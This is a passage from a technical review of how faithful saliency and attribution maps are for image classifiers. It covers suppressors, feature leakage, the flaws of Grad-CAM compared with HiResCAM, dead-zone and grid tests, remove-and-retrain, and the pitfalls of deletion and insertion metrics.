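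For every method except deconvolution, the lightness channel's share of the credit rose in lightened pictures and fell in darkened ones, regardless of how the network had been trained. For methods that multiply by the pixel's value, this follows almost directly from the multiplication. Deconvolution gave the lightness channel extra credit for both darkened and lightened pictures, but only in the class-linked networks. This is the right pattern, but it doesn't outweigh the method's other weaknesses.

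Both studies used small convolutional networks and each method's default settings, so the numbers may differ for larger models.

### Pixels that help without being evidence

Pixels that carry no information about the label on their own can still help a model predict it. If they distort other pixels that are related to the label, the model can use them to remove the distortion. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor.

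Suppose pixel a lies on a dog and pixel b lies on a black wall beside it. The dog contributes 0.4 to a, and a watermark, when present, adds 0.3 to both pixels. The model computes y = a − b, which cancels the watermark.

| | a | b | y | Gradient × input for a | Gradient × input for b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No watermark | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Watermark | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 | −0.3 |

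Pixel b alone carries no information about whether the picture shows a dog. But if we set b to 0 in the watermarked picture and leave a alone, y rises from 0.4 to 0.7. By the definition in the opening section, b drives the output, so a faithful map has to give it credit. Removing the watermark from both pixels leaves y at 0.4. The signed scores are consistent with this, since the watermark adds 0.3 to one pixel's score and −0.3 to the other's. If we take absolute values, the watermark raises the total credit from 0.4 to 1.0, even though it has no net effect on y.

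Clark and colleagues favour a stricter standard, proposed by Wilming and colleagues in 2022, under which an input can be important only if it is statistically associated with the label. They point out that someone who saw a suppressor credited might "correct" a sound model and make it worse. They also object that tests of faithfulness give methods higher scores for crediting suppressors.

The two standards suit different purposes. A map meant to show what moved this model's output should credit suppressors, but for someone looking for shortcuts, that credit is a false alarm that the map alone can't rule out. Someone who suspects a particular watermark can check the dataset by counting how often it appears in pictures with and without dogs. For less obvious features, Clark and colleagues recommend combining the model with statistical tests of each feature's association with the label.

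Suppression probably doesn't explain the watermark results. If it did, the attribution methods should have given the watermark more credit in the balanced networks, whose training favored cancelling it, than in networks trained without watermarks. All five methods showed the opposite.

### When the background matters and the map shows the object

A map that highlights the most conspicuous object in a photograph can seem reassuring even when the model's predictions reflect something else. *Lost in Context* (Adhikari, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a ResNet-50's predictions for a picture of a sofa reflected the lakeside or coastal setting, but the Grad-CAM map for the top prediction highlighted the sofa.

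Backgrounds affect these models' accuracy. In pictures from nine broad classes, swapping the original background for one from another class reduced ResNet-50's accuracy from 95.9% to as low as 82.1%. A different background from the same class reduced it to 89.6%. Across four kinds of background change, accuracy fell by an average of 10.0 percentage points for ResNet-50, 11.4 for a vision transformer and 15.0 for EfficientNet. Fog, blur and similar damage to the original background lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by only 2.5 points on average.

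The maps hardly reflected these differences. Among correctly classified pictures, the background's share of the credit stayed about the same whether the background was original, related or misleading. This may be accurate, because a model that gets the right answer on a misleading background may have relied on the object. The background's share was about 20% higher in misclassified pictures, so the maps contain some information about context.

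Adhikari and colleagues were most surprised that backgrounds painted black still received over 30% of the credit, which they compare to crediting suppressors. However, they had selected pictures in which the background filled more than 30% of the area, so a uniform map would also have given it more than 30%. Maps from late layers are also coarse, and some of the object's credit spills over its outline. Painting the background black also affected the model, reducing ResNet-50's accuracy to 88.1%.

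The sofa example is a useful warning, but one example can't show how common the problem is. To check a case like this, we could replace the lake and the sofa separately and see which change lowers the "lakeside" logit more.

### Removing the highlighted pixels and training again

If a map marks the important pixels, removing them should make the label harder to predict. But a network may also fail because it wasn't trained on pictures with missing pixels. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and a trained ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new ResNet-50 trained on such pictures reached 63.53%, so most of the information needed to predict the label was still there, but the original network couldn't use it.

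Hooker and colleagues tested maps with a method called remove-and-retrain (ROAR). They computed a map for every training and test picture, replaced the highest-scoring pixels with the average colour, trained a new network from scratch and measured its accuracy. If a map is good, removing its highest-scoring pixels should lower accuracy more than removing random ones. They repeated this five times for each setting on three datasets.

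Removing the pixels ranked highest by Gradients, Integrated Gradients or guided backpropagation lowered accuracy less than removing random pixels, at every level from 10% to 90% of the image. These methods did no better than an edge filter. SmoothGrad didn't help, but squaring the noisy gradients before averaging them, or taking their variance, did far better than random removal. The pixels removed using those two variants tended to cover whole objects, while those removed using the other methods were scattered across the picture.

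That difference suggests that ROAR partly measures how smooth a map is. Neighbouring pixels carry similar information, so a new network can compensate for scattered missing pixels more easily than for a missing object. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports that, on small photographs, removing up to 70% of the pixels by Integrated Gradients or guided backpropagation didn't reduce accuracy. Grad-CAM did well, and another method matched it once the researchers smoothed its maps. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) proves that a map can get a better ROAR score while containing less information about the model, and finds that blurring a map often improves its score.

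Smoothness doesn't explain why some maps did worse than random, since random removal is scattered too. The shape of the holes may reveal the object. For example, if a map traces a bird's outline, removing those pixels leaves a bird-shaped hole.

ROAR also evaluates a new network, which may rely on evidence the original ignored. Poor results are therefore a reason to doubt a map, but they don't show that it misrepresents the original model.

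Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, compare the two ends of a map's ranking. Their measure, DiffROAR, is

accuracy after training on only the top k% of pixels − accuracy after training on only the bottom k%

A useful map should score above zero, and a random one should score zero on average. For ordinary ResNets on two sets of photographs, ranking pixels by the size of the gradient gave negative scores whenever k was below about 40%, meaning that the pixels with the smallest gradients were better for predicting the label than those with the largest. For simpler networks, scores were positive on pictures of house numbers and near zero on pictures of clothing.

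### Credit for where a digit might have been

Like ROAR, DiffROAR relies on new networks, so Shah and colleagues also built BlockMNIST, a dataset in which they knew which pixels mattered. Each picture has two blocks stacked in random order. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the label. The other contains the same square pattern in every picture, so it gives no information about the label.

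The networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and blacking out the pattern changed almost none of their predictions. Yet the gradient maps highlighted both the digit and the pattern. The researchers suspected that the maps highlighted the pattern because other pictures had a digit in that position, and they called this "feature leakage". To test the idea, they trained networks on pictures whose digit was always at the top. The maps then highlighted the digit and left the pattern mostly blank. This is good evidence for leakage, because the pattern was the same and the only change was that no training picture had a digit in its position.

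A simple model shows how leakage can arise. Let p and q describe the top and bottom blocks, with +1 for the digit 1, −1 for the digit 0 and 0 for the pattern. The model y = p + q always gets the right answer. For a picture with a 1 at the top, p = 1 and q = 0, but the gradient of y is 1 for both blocks.

The gradient is correct, since drawing a digit in the bottom block would change the output. But that would be a different picture, and someone who reads the map as an explanation of this one will think the pattern supported the answer. Multiplying the gradient by the input gives the right scores here, 1 and 0, but only because the example represents the pattern as zero, whereas the real pattern has bright lines.

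Integrated Gradients, LRP, guided backpropagation, SmoothGrad and occlusion also leaked, and LRP sometimes highlighted only the pattern. The occlusion result is surprising because the method tests pixels by covering them. Occlusion may have detected real changes in the logit that were too small to change the predicted label.

Shah and colleagues also proved that leakage can occur in an idealised version of the task. Each picture has d blocks and faint background noise, and the signal appears in one of the first d/2 blocks, chosen at random. A maximum-margin classifier separates the two classes by the widest possible gap. They proved that, among networks with one hidden layer of unlimited width, at least one such classifier has a gradient that is equally large on every block that could contain the signal and zero on the others.

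Earlier mathematical work showed that training such a network, if it converges, leads to a maximum-margin classifier. The theorem doesn't prove that every trained network reaches this particular classifier, but in experiments, ordinary networks with 10,000 hidden units spread their gradients evenly over the possible positions, as the theorem predicts.

### Why adversarially trained networks leak less

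Adversarial training alters each training picture slightly, in whatever way most increases the network's error. In networks trained this way, gradients highlighted the digit and not the pattern. These networks' DiffROAR scores on real photographs were positive at every level below 100% and rose as the researchers allowed larger alterations in training.

A version of the task with ten numbers per picture suggests why. One of the first five numbers is +1 or −1, and all the others are 0. The model y = x₁ + … + x₅ gives the right sign. Suppose an attacker can change each number by 0.35. If the nonzero number is +1, the attacker can lower it to 0.65 and lower the other four numbers in the sum to −0.35, so y becomes 0.65 − 1.4 = −0.75, which has the wrong sign.

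A robust model has to ignore small values. One way to do this is to replace each xᵢ in the sum with

ReLU(3xᵢ − 1) − ReLU(−3xᵢ − 1)

After the same attack, the signal contributes 0.95 and each empty position contributes −0.05, so y = 0.75, which has the right sign. In the original picture, both units at each empty position are off, so the gradient is zero everywhere except at the signal.

Shah and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that adversarial training leads to a model of this form. They do prove that the gradients of such a model would pick out the signal. In the networks they trained, the most influential units tended to respond to a single position, and most biases were negative, as in the formula.

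The cleaner maps come from adversarially trained networks, which are less accurate on ordinary pictures. These maps are a reason to consider adversarial training for a new model, but they don't explain an ordinary network already in use.

### Gradients that show what a class looks like

Most classifiers turn their logits into probabilities with the softmax function:

p(i | x) = exp(fᵢ(x)) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x))

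Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that this holds even if the amount depends on the picture, as any function g(x). Each logit's gradient then changes by the gradient of g, so a designer could make a gradient map look like almost anything without changing any predictions.

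Suppose a classifier has two input pixels, a and b, and computes a "cat" logit of 2a and a "dog" logit of b. At a = b = 1, the logits are 2 and 1, and the probability of "cat" is 73%. The gradient of the "cat" logit is 2 for a and 0 for b. If we add 5b to both logits, they become 7 and 6, and the probability is still 73%. But the gradient of the "cat" logit is now 2 for a and 5 for b, so b looks like the main reason for "cat", although raising b makes "cat" less likely.

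The map accurately shows what drives the logit, but a single logit doesn't determine the prediction. The difference between the two logits is 2a − b in both versions, so its gradient is also the same in both. Srinivas and Fleuret recommend that deletion tests track probabilities or accuracy instead of logits. The training loss is also unaffected by g, but they show that adding a tiny, rapid ripple to the loss can change its gradient greatly while barely changing its value.

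If designers can reshape the gradients so freely, why do ordinary networks have gradients that make sense to people? Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that the network contains an implicit model of what each class looks like. We can treat exp(fᵢ(x)) as proportional to how likely picture x is among pictures of class i. The logit's gradient then shows how to change the pixels to make the picture more typical of that class. But features that are typical of a class may not distinguish it from other classes. Fur, for example, is typical of both cats and dogs, so a "dog" gradient might highlight it even if it doesn't help the network tell dogs from cats.

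To test the idea, they trained ResNets on small photographs with an extra term that made the implicit model fit the real pictures either better or worse. They then generated pictures by following each network's gradients and had a separate classifier label them. It recognised the intended class 59% of the time for an ordinary network, 73% with the better fit and 16% with the worse fit. The better fit also produced clearer gradient maps, which better identified pixels that the researchers could remove without hurting accuracy.

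One experiment used gradients from the better-fitting network to choose which pixels to remove from the ordinary network's input. These gradients identified pixels that were unimportant to the ordinary network better than its own gradients did. They can't reflect weights that only the ordinary network has, so they probably succeeded because they captured what the classes look like in general.

The explanation isn't settled. A simpler penalty that only kept gradients small produced even more recognisable pictures, at 80%, although it wasn't designed to improve the implicit model. Smoother gradients might therefore be the real cause of the clearer maps. Srinivas and Fleuret also leave open why ordinary training would produce a good implicit model.

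## Can a map highlight pixels that cannot affect the output?

The watermark and BlockMNIST experiments controlled what the training images contained, but a trained network may not use that content as the designer intended. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on synthetic images in which objects at the centre and near the edge both determined the label. The network reached 100% accuracy using only the objects near the edge. A map that left the centre blank would be correct for this network, but it would look wrong to anyone who judged it by the images' design.

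Researchers can avoid this problem by removing every connection between part of the image and the output. Any credit a map then gives to that part is a mistake, whatever the network has learned.

### A classifier with a dead zone

In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) trained a variant of VGG-16 on ImageNet. Its last convolutional layer has a grid of 14 × 14 positions, and three fully connected layers turn the activations there into logits. Before training, the researchers fixed at zero every weight from the bottom nine rows of the grid to the first fully connected layer, so only the top five rows could affect the output.

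Those five rows depend on much more than the top third of the image. Each unit in this layer has a receptive field 196 pixels wide, by the formula in the opening section. The units in the fifth row are centred near pixel row 72, so their receptive fields extend down to row 170. The bottom 54 of the image's 224 rows, about 24% of its area, therefore cannot affect the output. The researchers call this region the dead zone.

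The network had the right label among its top five guesses for 87.0% of validation images, compared with 90.4% for the same network without the cut. The drop was probably small because ImageNet photographs tend to have their subject in the centre.

The researchers then made two sets of 100 images with an animal in the dead zone and another of the same kind above it. For STACK-MIX, they joined the top of one photograph to the bottom of another. For STACK-GEN, they used an image generator to create pictures of one animal on top of the other. They took the square root of the sum of the squared scores in the dead zone and divided it by the same quantity for the whole map. This ratio would be 49% for a map with the same score everywhere.

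| Method | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
|---|---|---|
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7% | 55.8% |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7% | 32.0% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8% | 28.5% |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8% | 22.8% |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7% | 21.6% |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0% | 20.8% |
| Score-CAM | 19.9% | 18.5% |
| HiResCAM | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Every method except HiResCAM gave the dead zone nonzero scores. Eigen-CAM did no better than a uniform map, which is unsurprising because it uses nothing after the chosen layer. The other methods gave the dead zone a smaller share of the total than its share of the area. A value of 22.7% means that the dead zone held about 5% of the sum of squared scores, compared with 24% for a uniform map. But the correct figure is zero, and the false highlights are easy to see in the example maps.

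### One weight for the whole channel

Grad-CAM gives this false credit because it multiplies a whole channel by its average gradient. Suppose a layer has one channel and two positions, and the later layers compute y = 3 × top + 0 × bottom + 1. The bottom position cannot affect y, but it has the stronger activation.

| | Top | Bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 2 | 4 |
| Gradient of y | 3 | 0 |
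| Grad-CAM | 3 | 6 |
| HiResCAM | 6 | 0 |

The average gradient is 1.5, so Grad-CAM gives the bottom position twice the score of the top one. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, proposed multiplying each activation by the gradient at its own position:

L(p) = Σₖ ∂y/∂Aᵏ(p) × Aᵏ(p)

This is gradient × input with the layer's activations as the input. A position that can't affect the output has a gradient of zero, so its score is zero.

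Averaging can also reverse the sign of a contribution. If the bottom weight were −1 instead of 0, the average gradient would be 1 and Grad-CAM would give 2 and 4. HiResCAM would give 6 and −4, correctly showing that the bottom position lowered the output. Draelos and Carin point out that each channel's part of a Grad-CAM map can only copy the channel's pattern of activation or invert all of it. Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM find their weights by masking the image or removing channels instead of using gradients, but they still use one weight per channel, so they have the same problem.

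*SVD-Fusion CAM* (Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2026) describes the flaw more generally. Grad-CAM in effect replaces the true gradients with weights that are the same at every position, here (1.5, 1.5) instead of (3, 0). The paper proves that the best combination of one spatial pattern and one set of channel weights always approximates the gradients at least as well as Grad-CAM's weights do, and does better unless a flat pattern is among the best choices. The mismatch is likely to be worst when the evidence occupies a small area, such as a small tumour in a scan.

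Grad-CAM's flaw disappears when the gradient is the same at every position, as it is at the last convolutional layer of the networks CAM was designed for, including standard ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets. At that layer, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give the same map after rescaling. The flaw affects networks like VGG and maps taken from earlier layers, but not the usual Grad-CAM map of an unmodified ResNet-50.

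HiResCAM's guarantee is limited too. If a network ends in a single fully connected layer, the scores at the last convolutional layer add up to the logit minus its bias. If it ends in several, as VGG-16 does, positions cut off from the output still get zero, but Draelos and Carin don't guarantee that the other scores are right.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove that the problem can occur before any training. Their theorem covers a network with one convolutional layer, a pooling step and one linear layer, with random weights and the lower half of the grid cut off from the output. With more than 20 channels, the expected Grad-CAM score is positive wherever the image isn't black, including in the lower half, and its lower bound grows with the brightness of the patch. This is partly because Grad-CAM ends with a ReLU, which sets negative scores to zero. Before that step, random weights make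 a score as likely to be negative as positive. The theorem explains why Grad-CAM gives higher scores to more active regions, but the trained network is better evidence that this happens in practice.

### Why the less faithful map can look better

Draelos and Carin compared Grad-CAM and HiResCAM on everyday photographs, using a ResNet and a DenseNet they had modified so that the maps would differ. Crowd workers made 3,750 judgements about pairs of maps for the ResNet. For most kinds of object, they judged the Grad-CAM map to be larger, smoother and more focused on the object. Grad-CAM maps also overlapped the objects' true outlines slightly more. For the ResNet, the average overlap was 31.8% with Grad-CAM and 29.1% with HiResCAM.

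A user who prefers the map that best covers the object would therefore tend to choose Grad-CAM, even though HiResCAM gives the exact contribution of each position in these networks. The difference could matter in medicine. In the researchers' chest scan examples, Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall for two lung abnormalities, while HiResCAM showed that the model had used the lungs.

### Four pictures that cannot affect each other

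*Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2022) tested a wider range of methods with a setting called DiFull. DiFull arranges four photographs in a 2 × 2 grid, passes each through the convolutional layers separately and gives each its own classification layers, so the logit for the top-left photograph can't depend on the other three. The bottom-right photograph shows the same class as the top-left, so a method that highlights anything resembling the class will highlight both.

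The score is the share of positive credit that falls on the correct photograph. A perfect map scores 1 and a uniform map scores 0.25. The first experiments used VGG11 and ResNet18. An extended version, *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023), added five more convolutional networks, with similar results.

- Gradients, guided backpropagation, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients were almost perfect, because the gradient is zero for every disconnected pixel.
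- Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Ablation-CAM and Score-CAM credited both photographs of the repeated class. Layer-CAM, which weights each position separately, did not.
- Occlusion did well, since covering a disconnected photograph leaves the logit unchanged.
- RISE did poorly, because a pixel with no effect gets the average output over the random masks instead of zero.

The ResNets fail with Grad-CAM partly because of the test itself. Each set of classification layers averages over one quarter of the grid, so the gradient is uniform within that quarter and zero elsewhere, whereas in an ordinary ResNet it is uniform everywhere.

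LRP also scored almost perfectly when it used the positive-only z⁺ rule in the convolutional layers, but this result depends on how the network is written. Take y = 3 × top, with top = 2 and bottom = 4 as before. Adding 100 × bottom and −100 × bottom as separate contributions doesn't change y, because they cancel. The positive contributions are now 6 from the top and 400 from the bottom, so the z⁺ rule gives 98.5% of the credit to the bottom position, which has no effect on y. The basic LRP rule also counts the −400, so it gives the bottom position zero. Rao and colleagues made a similar change to VGG19, and nearly all the credit moved to the disconnected photographs. An ordinary network is unlikely to contain such an extreme case, but nothing in the z⁺ rule prevents false credit.

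A perfect DiFull score is only weak evidence for a method, because the test doesn't measure whether the method distributes credit correctly within the right photograph. Guided backpropagation passes, for instance, although its maps hardly differ between classes. Zhang and colleagues addressed this by setting a network's weights by hand so that it counted pixels of certain colours and output the most common colour, which meant that every coloured pixel's role was known. The attribution method DeepSHAP highlighted the right pixels but gave both positive and negative scores to neighbouring pixels of similar colour.

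### Comparing methods at the same layer

Grad-CAM usually explains only the last few layers, while Integrated Gradients explains the whole network. For a fairer comparison, Rao and colleagues applied each method to the pixels, to a middle layer and to the last convolutional layer. In this comparison they also used ordinary grids of four photographs, each from a different class, in which every photograph can affect every logit.

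Gradient × input and Integrated Gradients placed positive credit outside the correct photograph almost as often as inside it when computed at the pixels. Both did about as well as Grad-CAM when computed at the last convolutional layer. Grad-CAM did poorly at early layers, where it highlighted edges in all four photographs. Its apparent advantage over the other two methods therefore came mostly from the choice of layer.

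Blurring the pixel-level maps also narrowed the gap. Each map gets a score for how much of its positive credit falls on the correct photograph. After a wide blur, the rank correlation between these scores for pixel-level Integrated Gradients and last-layer Grad-CAM rose from 0.30 to 0.78 on VGG19, but only from 0.16 to 0.48 on ResNet152. Much of the apparent noise in a pixel-level map therefore seems to average out to a sensible coarse pattern, at least in some networks.

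LRP with the positive-only rule did well at every depth. Rao and colleagues suggest this is because the rule preserves the signs that relevance had at the last layer, so the pixel-level map gets its rough placement from that layer. This fits Sixt and colleagues' finding that the later layers mainly make whole regions of such a map brighter or dimmer. A grid test measures whether a map highlights the right region, not whether the detail within that region is right.

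### Stretching a late map over the image

Draelos and Carin consider it acceptable to enlarge a late-layer map to the size of the image, because typical convolutional networks preserve spatial relationships. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) gives a typical interpretation, in which each cell of a 14 × 14 Grad-CAM map corresponds to a 16 × 16-pixel patch and is therefore too coarse to show the boundaries between fingers.

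That interpretation assumes that an activation in a late layer still represents the pixels at the same position in the image. This is reasonable if most of the influence on a unit comes from pixels near the centre of its receptive field, as Luo and colleagues found on average, but unreliable if pixels farther away also matter.

In the network with the dead zone, a unit in the fifth row of the grid gets a band about 16 pixels high in the enlarged map, but any pixel from the top of the image down to row 170 can affect it. HiResCAM's enlarged map is blank below row 88, which is 61% of the image, although only the bottom 24% is cut off from the output. The 37% in between can affect the output but gets no credit. The network's high accuracy suggests that it uses some of those pixels, since the top 88 rows alone would often miss the main object. HiResCAM's map can therefore have serious omissions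 even though it scored perfectly on the dead-zone test.

Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) tested the assumption in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*. They studied bird classifiers that compare the activations at each position in a late layer with learned examples of parts, then draw a box on the image around the best match. They changed only pixels outside the box, choosing the changes that would most weaken the match. In one example, the match weakened by 75%, and in another, the box moved to a different place. The match therefore depended on pixels outside the box, but because these were worst-case changes, the results don't show how much those pixels contributed to the match in the original photograph.

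The enlargement itself can add errors. In *On the Incongruencies of Visual Explanations and Their Robustness*, Buono, Mashhadi and colleagues (2025) show examples in which enlarging a map from 7 to 224 pixels wide created false highlights or removed real ones. Different shapes could also become the same smooth blob. *Extending Class Activation Mapping Using Gaussian Receptive Field* (2020) describes an alternative that spreads each score over a Gaussian area matched to the effective receptive field. This shows more realistically how much of the image a position in a late layer covers, but a fixed Gaussian can't show which of those pixels mattered in a particular photograph.

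Combining maps from several layers helps most with small objects. In tests by Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues, the share of maps whose highest score fell on the target rose by 21 percentage points for the smallest objects and by 1 point for the largest. Earlier layers have finer grids and smaller receptive fields, so each position corresponds more closely to the pixels beneath it, but a sharper map still doesn't prove that those pixels drove the activation.

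## Does deleting or restoring the highlighted pixels prove a map right?

The dead-zone and grid tests need a specially rewired network. For an ordinary network, the usual test is to edit the photograph in order of the map's pixel scores and record the probability of the predicted class after each step. Deletion removes pixels, starting with the highest-scoring. Insertion starts from a blurred or blank image and restores the pixels in the same order. If the map is good, the probability should fall quickly under deletion and rise quickly under insertion.

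Researchers had been removing pixels in order of relevance since about 2015. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko gave the deletion and insertion tests their present form in *RISE* (2018), which also introduced the random-mask method of that name. They scored each test by the area under its curve, with the horizontal axis running from 0 to 1. A small area is good for deletion, and a large one for insertion.

Suppose a photograph has four equal regions: a dog on the left, a dog on the right, grass and sky. The model gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 if at least one dog is visible and 0.1 otherwise, and black replaces missing regions. If a map ranks the regions in the order left dog, right dog, grass, sky, insertion produces probabilities of 0.1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9. Averaging each neighbouring pair gives an area of (0.5 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9)/4 = 0.8. Deletion produces 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, for an area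 of (0.9 + 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.1)/4 = 0.4.

| Ranking | Insertion area | Deletion area |
|---|---|---|
| Left dog, right dog, grass, sky | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Left dog, grass, sky, right dog | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Grass, sky, left dog, right dog | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The second map ranks a dog below the sky but gets as high an insertion score as the first. *Are Objective Explanatory Evaluation metrics Trustworthy?* (2024) describes insertion as a test of whether the pixels are sufficient for the prediction, and deletion as a test of whether they are necessary. One dog is sufficient here, so the insertion score doesn't depend on where the map ranks the other. The deletion score does, because the probability drops only when both dogs are gone.

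Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère (2022) point out in *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods* that the areas under the deletion and insertion curves depend only on how the map ranks the pixels. Scores of 0.9, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 would produce the same curves as 0.9, 0.89, 0.88 and 0.87, although the first heatmap has a single bright spot and the second is bright all over.

The tests became standard because they need no human labels or retraining, work on any model whose output the user can read, and give one number per map. They also look causal, and *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020) treats deletion as a measure of how well a map represents the cause of a prediction. Each step does intervene on the real model, but the fill that replaces the removed evidence adds colours and edges of its own.

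### When the mask changes the answer

ResNets tend to classify a photograph as "maze" or "crossword" when someone blacks out random square patches of it. Balasubramanian and Feizi, in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, show how much this can distort a deletion curve. They removed 16 × 16-pixel patches from ImageNet photographs in three orders, using existing maps of the pixels that matter for each class, and measured the area under ResNet-50's accuracy curve.

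| What replaced the patches | Random order | Most salient first | Least salient first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.181 | 0.340 | 0.582 |
| Grey | 0.240 | 0.374 | 0.621 |
| Layer masking | 0.577 | 0.484 | 0.703 |

When the researchers replaced patches of the image with black or grey, accuracy fell faster if they removed patches in random order than if they removed the most salient ones first. A deletion test would therefore have rated a random ranking above a sensible one. This is probably because salient patches are next to each other, so removing them leaves one large hole, while removing random patches leaves small holes scattered across the image. When the researchers instead removed irregular segments that followed the contours of the image, removing the most salient segments reduced accuracy the most, regardless of what filled the gaps.

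The shape of a hole can also reveal what was removed, as with the bird-shaped holes that remove-and-retrain can leave. To measure this, Balasubramanian and Feizi masked each object exactly, then cut the mask into quarters and moved each quarter to the opposite corner. The broken mask covers the same area but no longer shows the object's outline. For classes such as sunglasses and obelisks, accuracy fell much less between the broken mask and the object-shaped one with a black or grey fill than with layer masking, their method designed to hide the outline from the model. This suggests that the model was still using the outline of a black or grey hole. The fill colour can also mislead the model, which often mistook a prairie grouse for a black grouse when the masks were black.

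Layer masking runs a convolutional network on the visible pixels only. Before each layer, it clears the hidden positions, then fills a strip along the edge of the hidden region with the average of the visible neighbours. It works inwards one position at a time until the strip is as wide as the layer's window. After the layer runs, an output position counts as visible if any visible position fed into it. The final averaging step includes only visible positions.

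The strip prevents false edges like the one that zero padding creates at the image border. On a plain grey wall, a black mask over the left column of the edge detector's window has the same effect as the padding. With layer masking, the hidden column takes the grey of its neighbours, and the activation stays at 0.2.

ResNet-50 stayed above 70% accuracy with half of the patches missing. Layer masking also improved LIME, which scores regions by hiding random sets of them. Greying out the 20 patches that LIME ranked highest reduced accuracy to 33.4% when LIME had used layer masking, but only to 60.9% when it had used grey. This result is fairly convincing because a test that greys out patches should, if anything, favour the maps made with grey.

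The method needs access to the network's layers, and it alters the forward pass, so the model being tested is not quite the deployed one. The alternatives also have drawbacks. Retraining on masked pictures, as in remove-and-retrain, produces a different model. A generative model can fill a hole realistically, but it may put a dog's missing snout back. In a vision transformer, users can simply drop the hidden patches.

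### Scores that disagree

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, tested the tests on a small convolutional network and 10,000 pictures of 32 × 32 pixels. They compared four attribution methods and an edge detector. One of their measures is the average drop in probability over L removal steps:

(1/(L + 1)) × Σₖ [f(x) − f(xₖ)]

where xₖ is the picture after k removals. They removed the highest-scoring pixels first in some runs and the lowest-scoring first in others. The drop should be large in the first case and small in the second.

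The ranking of the methods depended on the fill colour. When the highest-scoring pixels were removed first, gradient × input did best with the average colour, and a version of SHAP did best with random colours. The order of removal mattered even more. When the lowest-scoring pixels were removed first, the ranking reversed and the edge detector was among the best, although it does not use the model. Tomsett and colleagues explain that an edge map gives low scores to flat areas, and painting a flat area with the average colour removes little information. Painting along an edge mostly changes its contrast and leaves the edge visible.

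The measures were also inconsistent from picture to picture. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 if the methods rank in the same order on every picture and 0 if the agreement is no better than chance. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable, and the highest here was 0.48. The averages over all 10,000 pictures were precise, so these tests can give repeatable results about a method, but they are much weaker evidence about whether the map of a particular photograph is right. Tomsett and colleagues present their results as an example of what can go wrong with one network and don't claim that the metrics fail everywhere.

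*Poly-CAM* (2022) warns that insertion and deletion probably create abnormal images, and calls visual assessment the gold standard. Relying on visual assessment is worse than using a flawed metric, because people tend to prefer the map that covers the object, as Draelos and Carin found with Grad-CAM.

The choice of test also favours some methods. *Believe The HiPe* (2021) introduces a method that builds its maps by hiding parts of the image, and reports that the method should do well at insertion because the test alters images in a similar way. A method could go further and optimise the test score itself.

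### Optimising the insertion score

Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, did this deliberately to find out what a high score proves. Their method, Ensemble Quantile Optimization (EQO), looks for the pixels that raise the output most when 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the image is missing. At each level q, it gives every pixel a number α between 0, for the baseline x′, and 1, for the photograph x, and uses gradients to minimise

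−f(αx + (1 − α)x′) + β × |Σα − (1 − q)N|

where f is the logit of the predicted class, N is the number of pixels and β is a weight. The first term rewards a high logit and the second keeps the visible area at the required size. Each smaller mask must lie inside the next larger one, so the average of the five masks ranks all the pixels.

The table gives results for 3,000 ImageNet photographs per network. The last two rows show EQO with an added filter called ClipGrad. ρ measures how much of the insertion score remains after an intervention inside the network.

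| Method | VGG16 insertion | VGG16 deletion | VGG16 ρ | ResNet50 insertion | ResNet50 deletion | ResNet50 ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EQO, unconstrained | 0.729 | 0.185 | 0.793 | 0.849 | 0.207 | 0.822 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.453 | 0.102 | 0.388 | 0.563 | 0.139 | 0.433 |
| RISE | 0.431 | 0.103 | 0.357 | 0.480 | 0.125 | 0.382 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.098 | 0.039 | 0.357 | 0.154 | 0.065 | 0.335 |
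| EQO with value matching | 0.512 | 0.117 | 0.360 | 0.590 | 0.121 | 0.422 |
| EQO with binary matching | 0.566 | 0.081 | 0.423 | 0.626 | 0.093 | 0.458 |

Unconstrained EQO had by far the highest insertion scores, but its maps were scattered specks. In a check on 100 photographs, only 2.4% of the top-ranked fifth of pixels were in the largest connected piece, compared with 75.7% for EQO with value matching. Specks alone don't prove a map wrong, since a model could depend on scattered details.

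Deletion scores did indicate a problem with unconstrained EQO, which had the worst ones in the table. But deletion alone would be an unreliable test. Integrated Gradients has the best deletion scores here and the worst insertion scores. Its maps tend to be scattered, so part of their success on deletion may come from breaking up the picture, as the random patches did.
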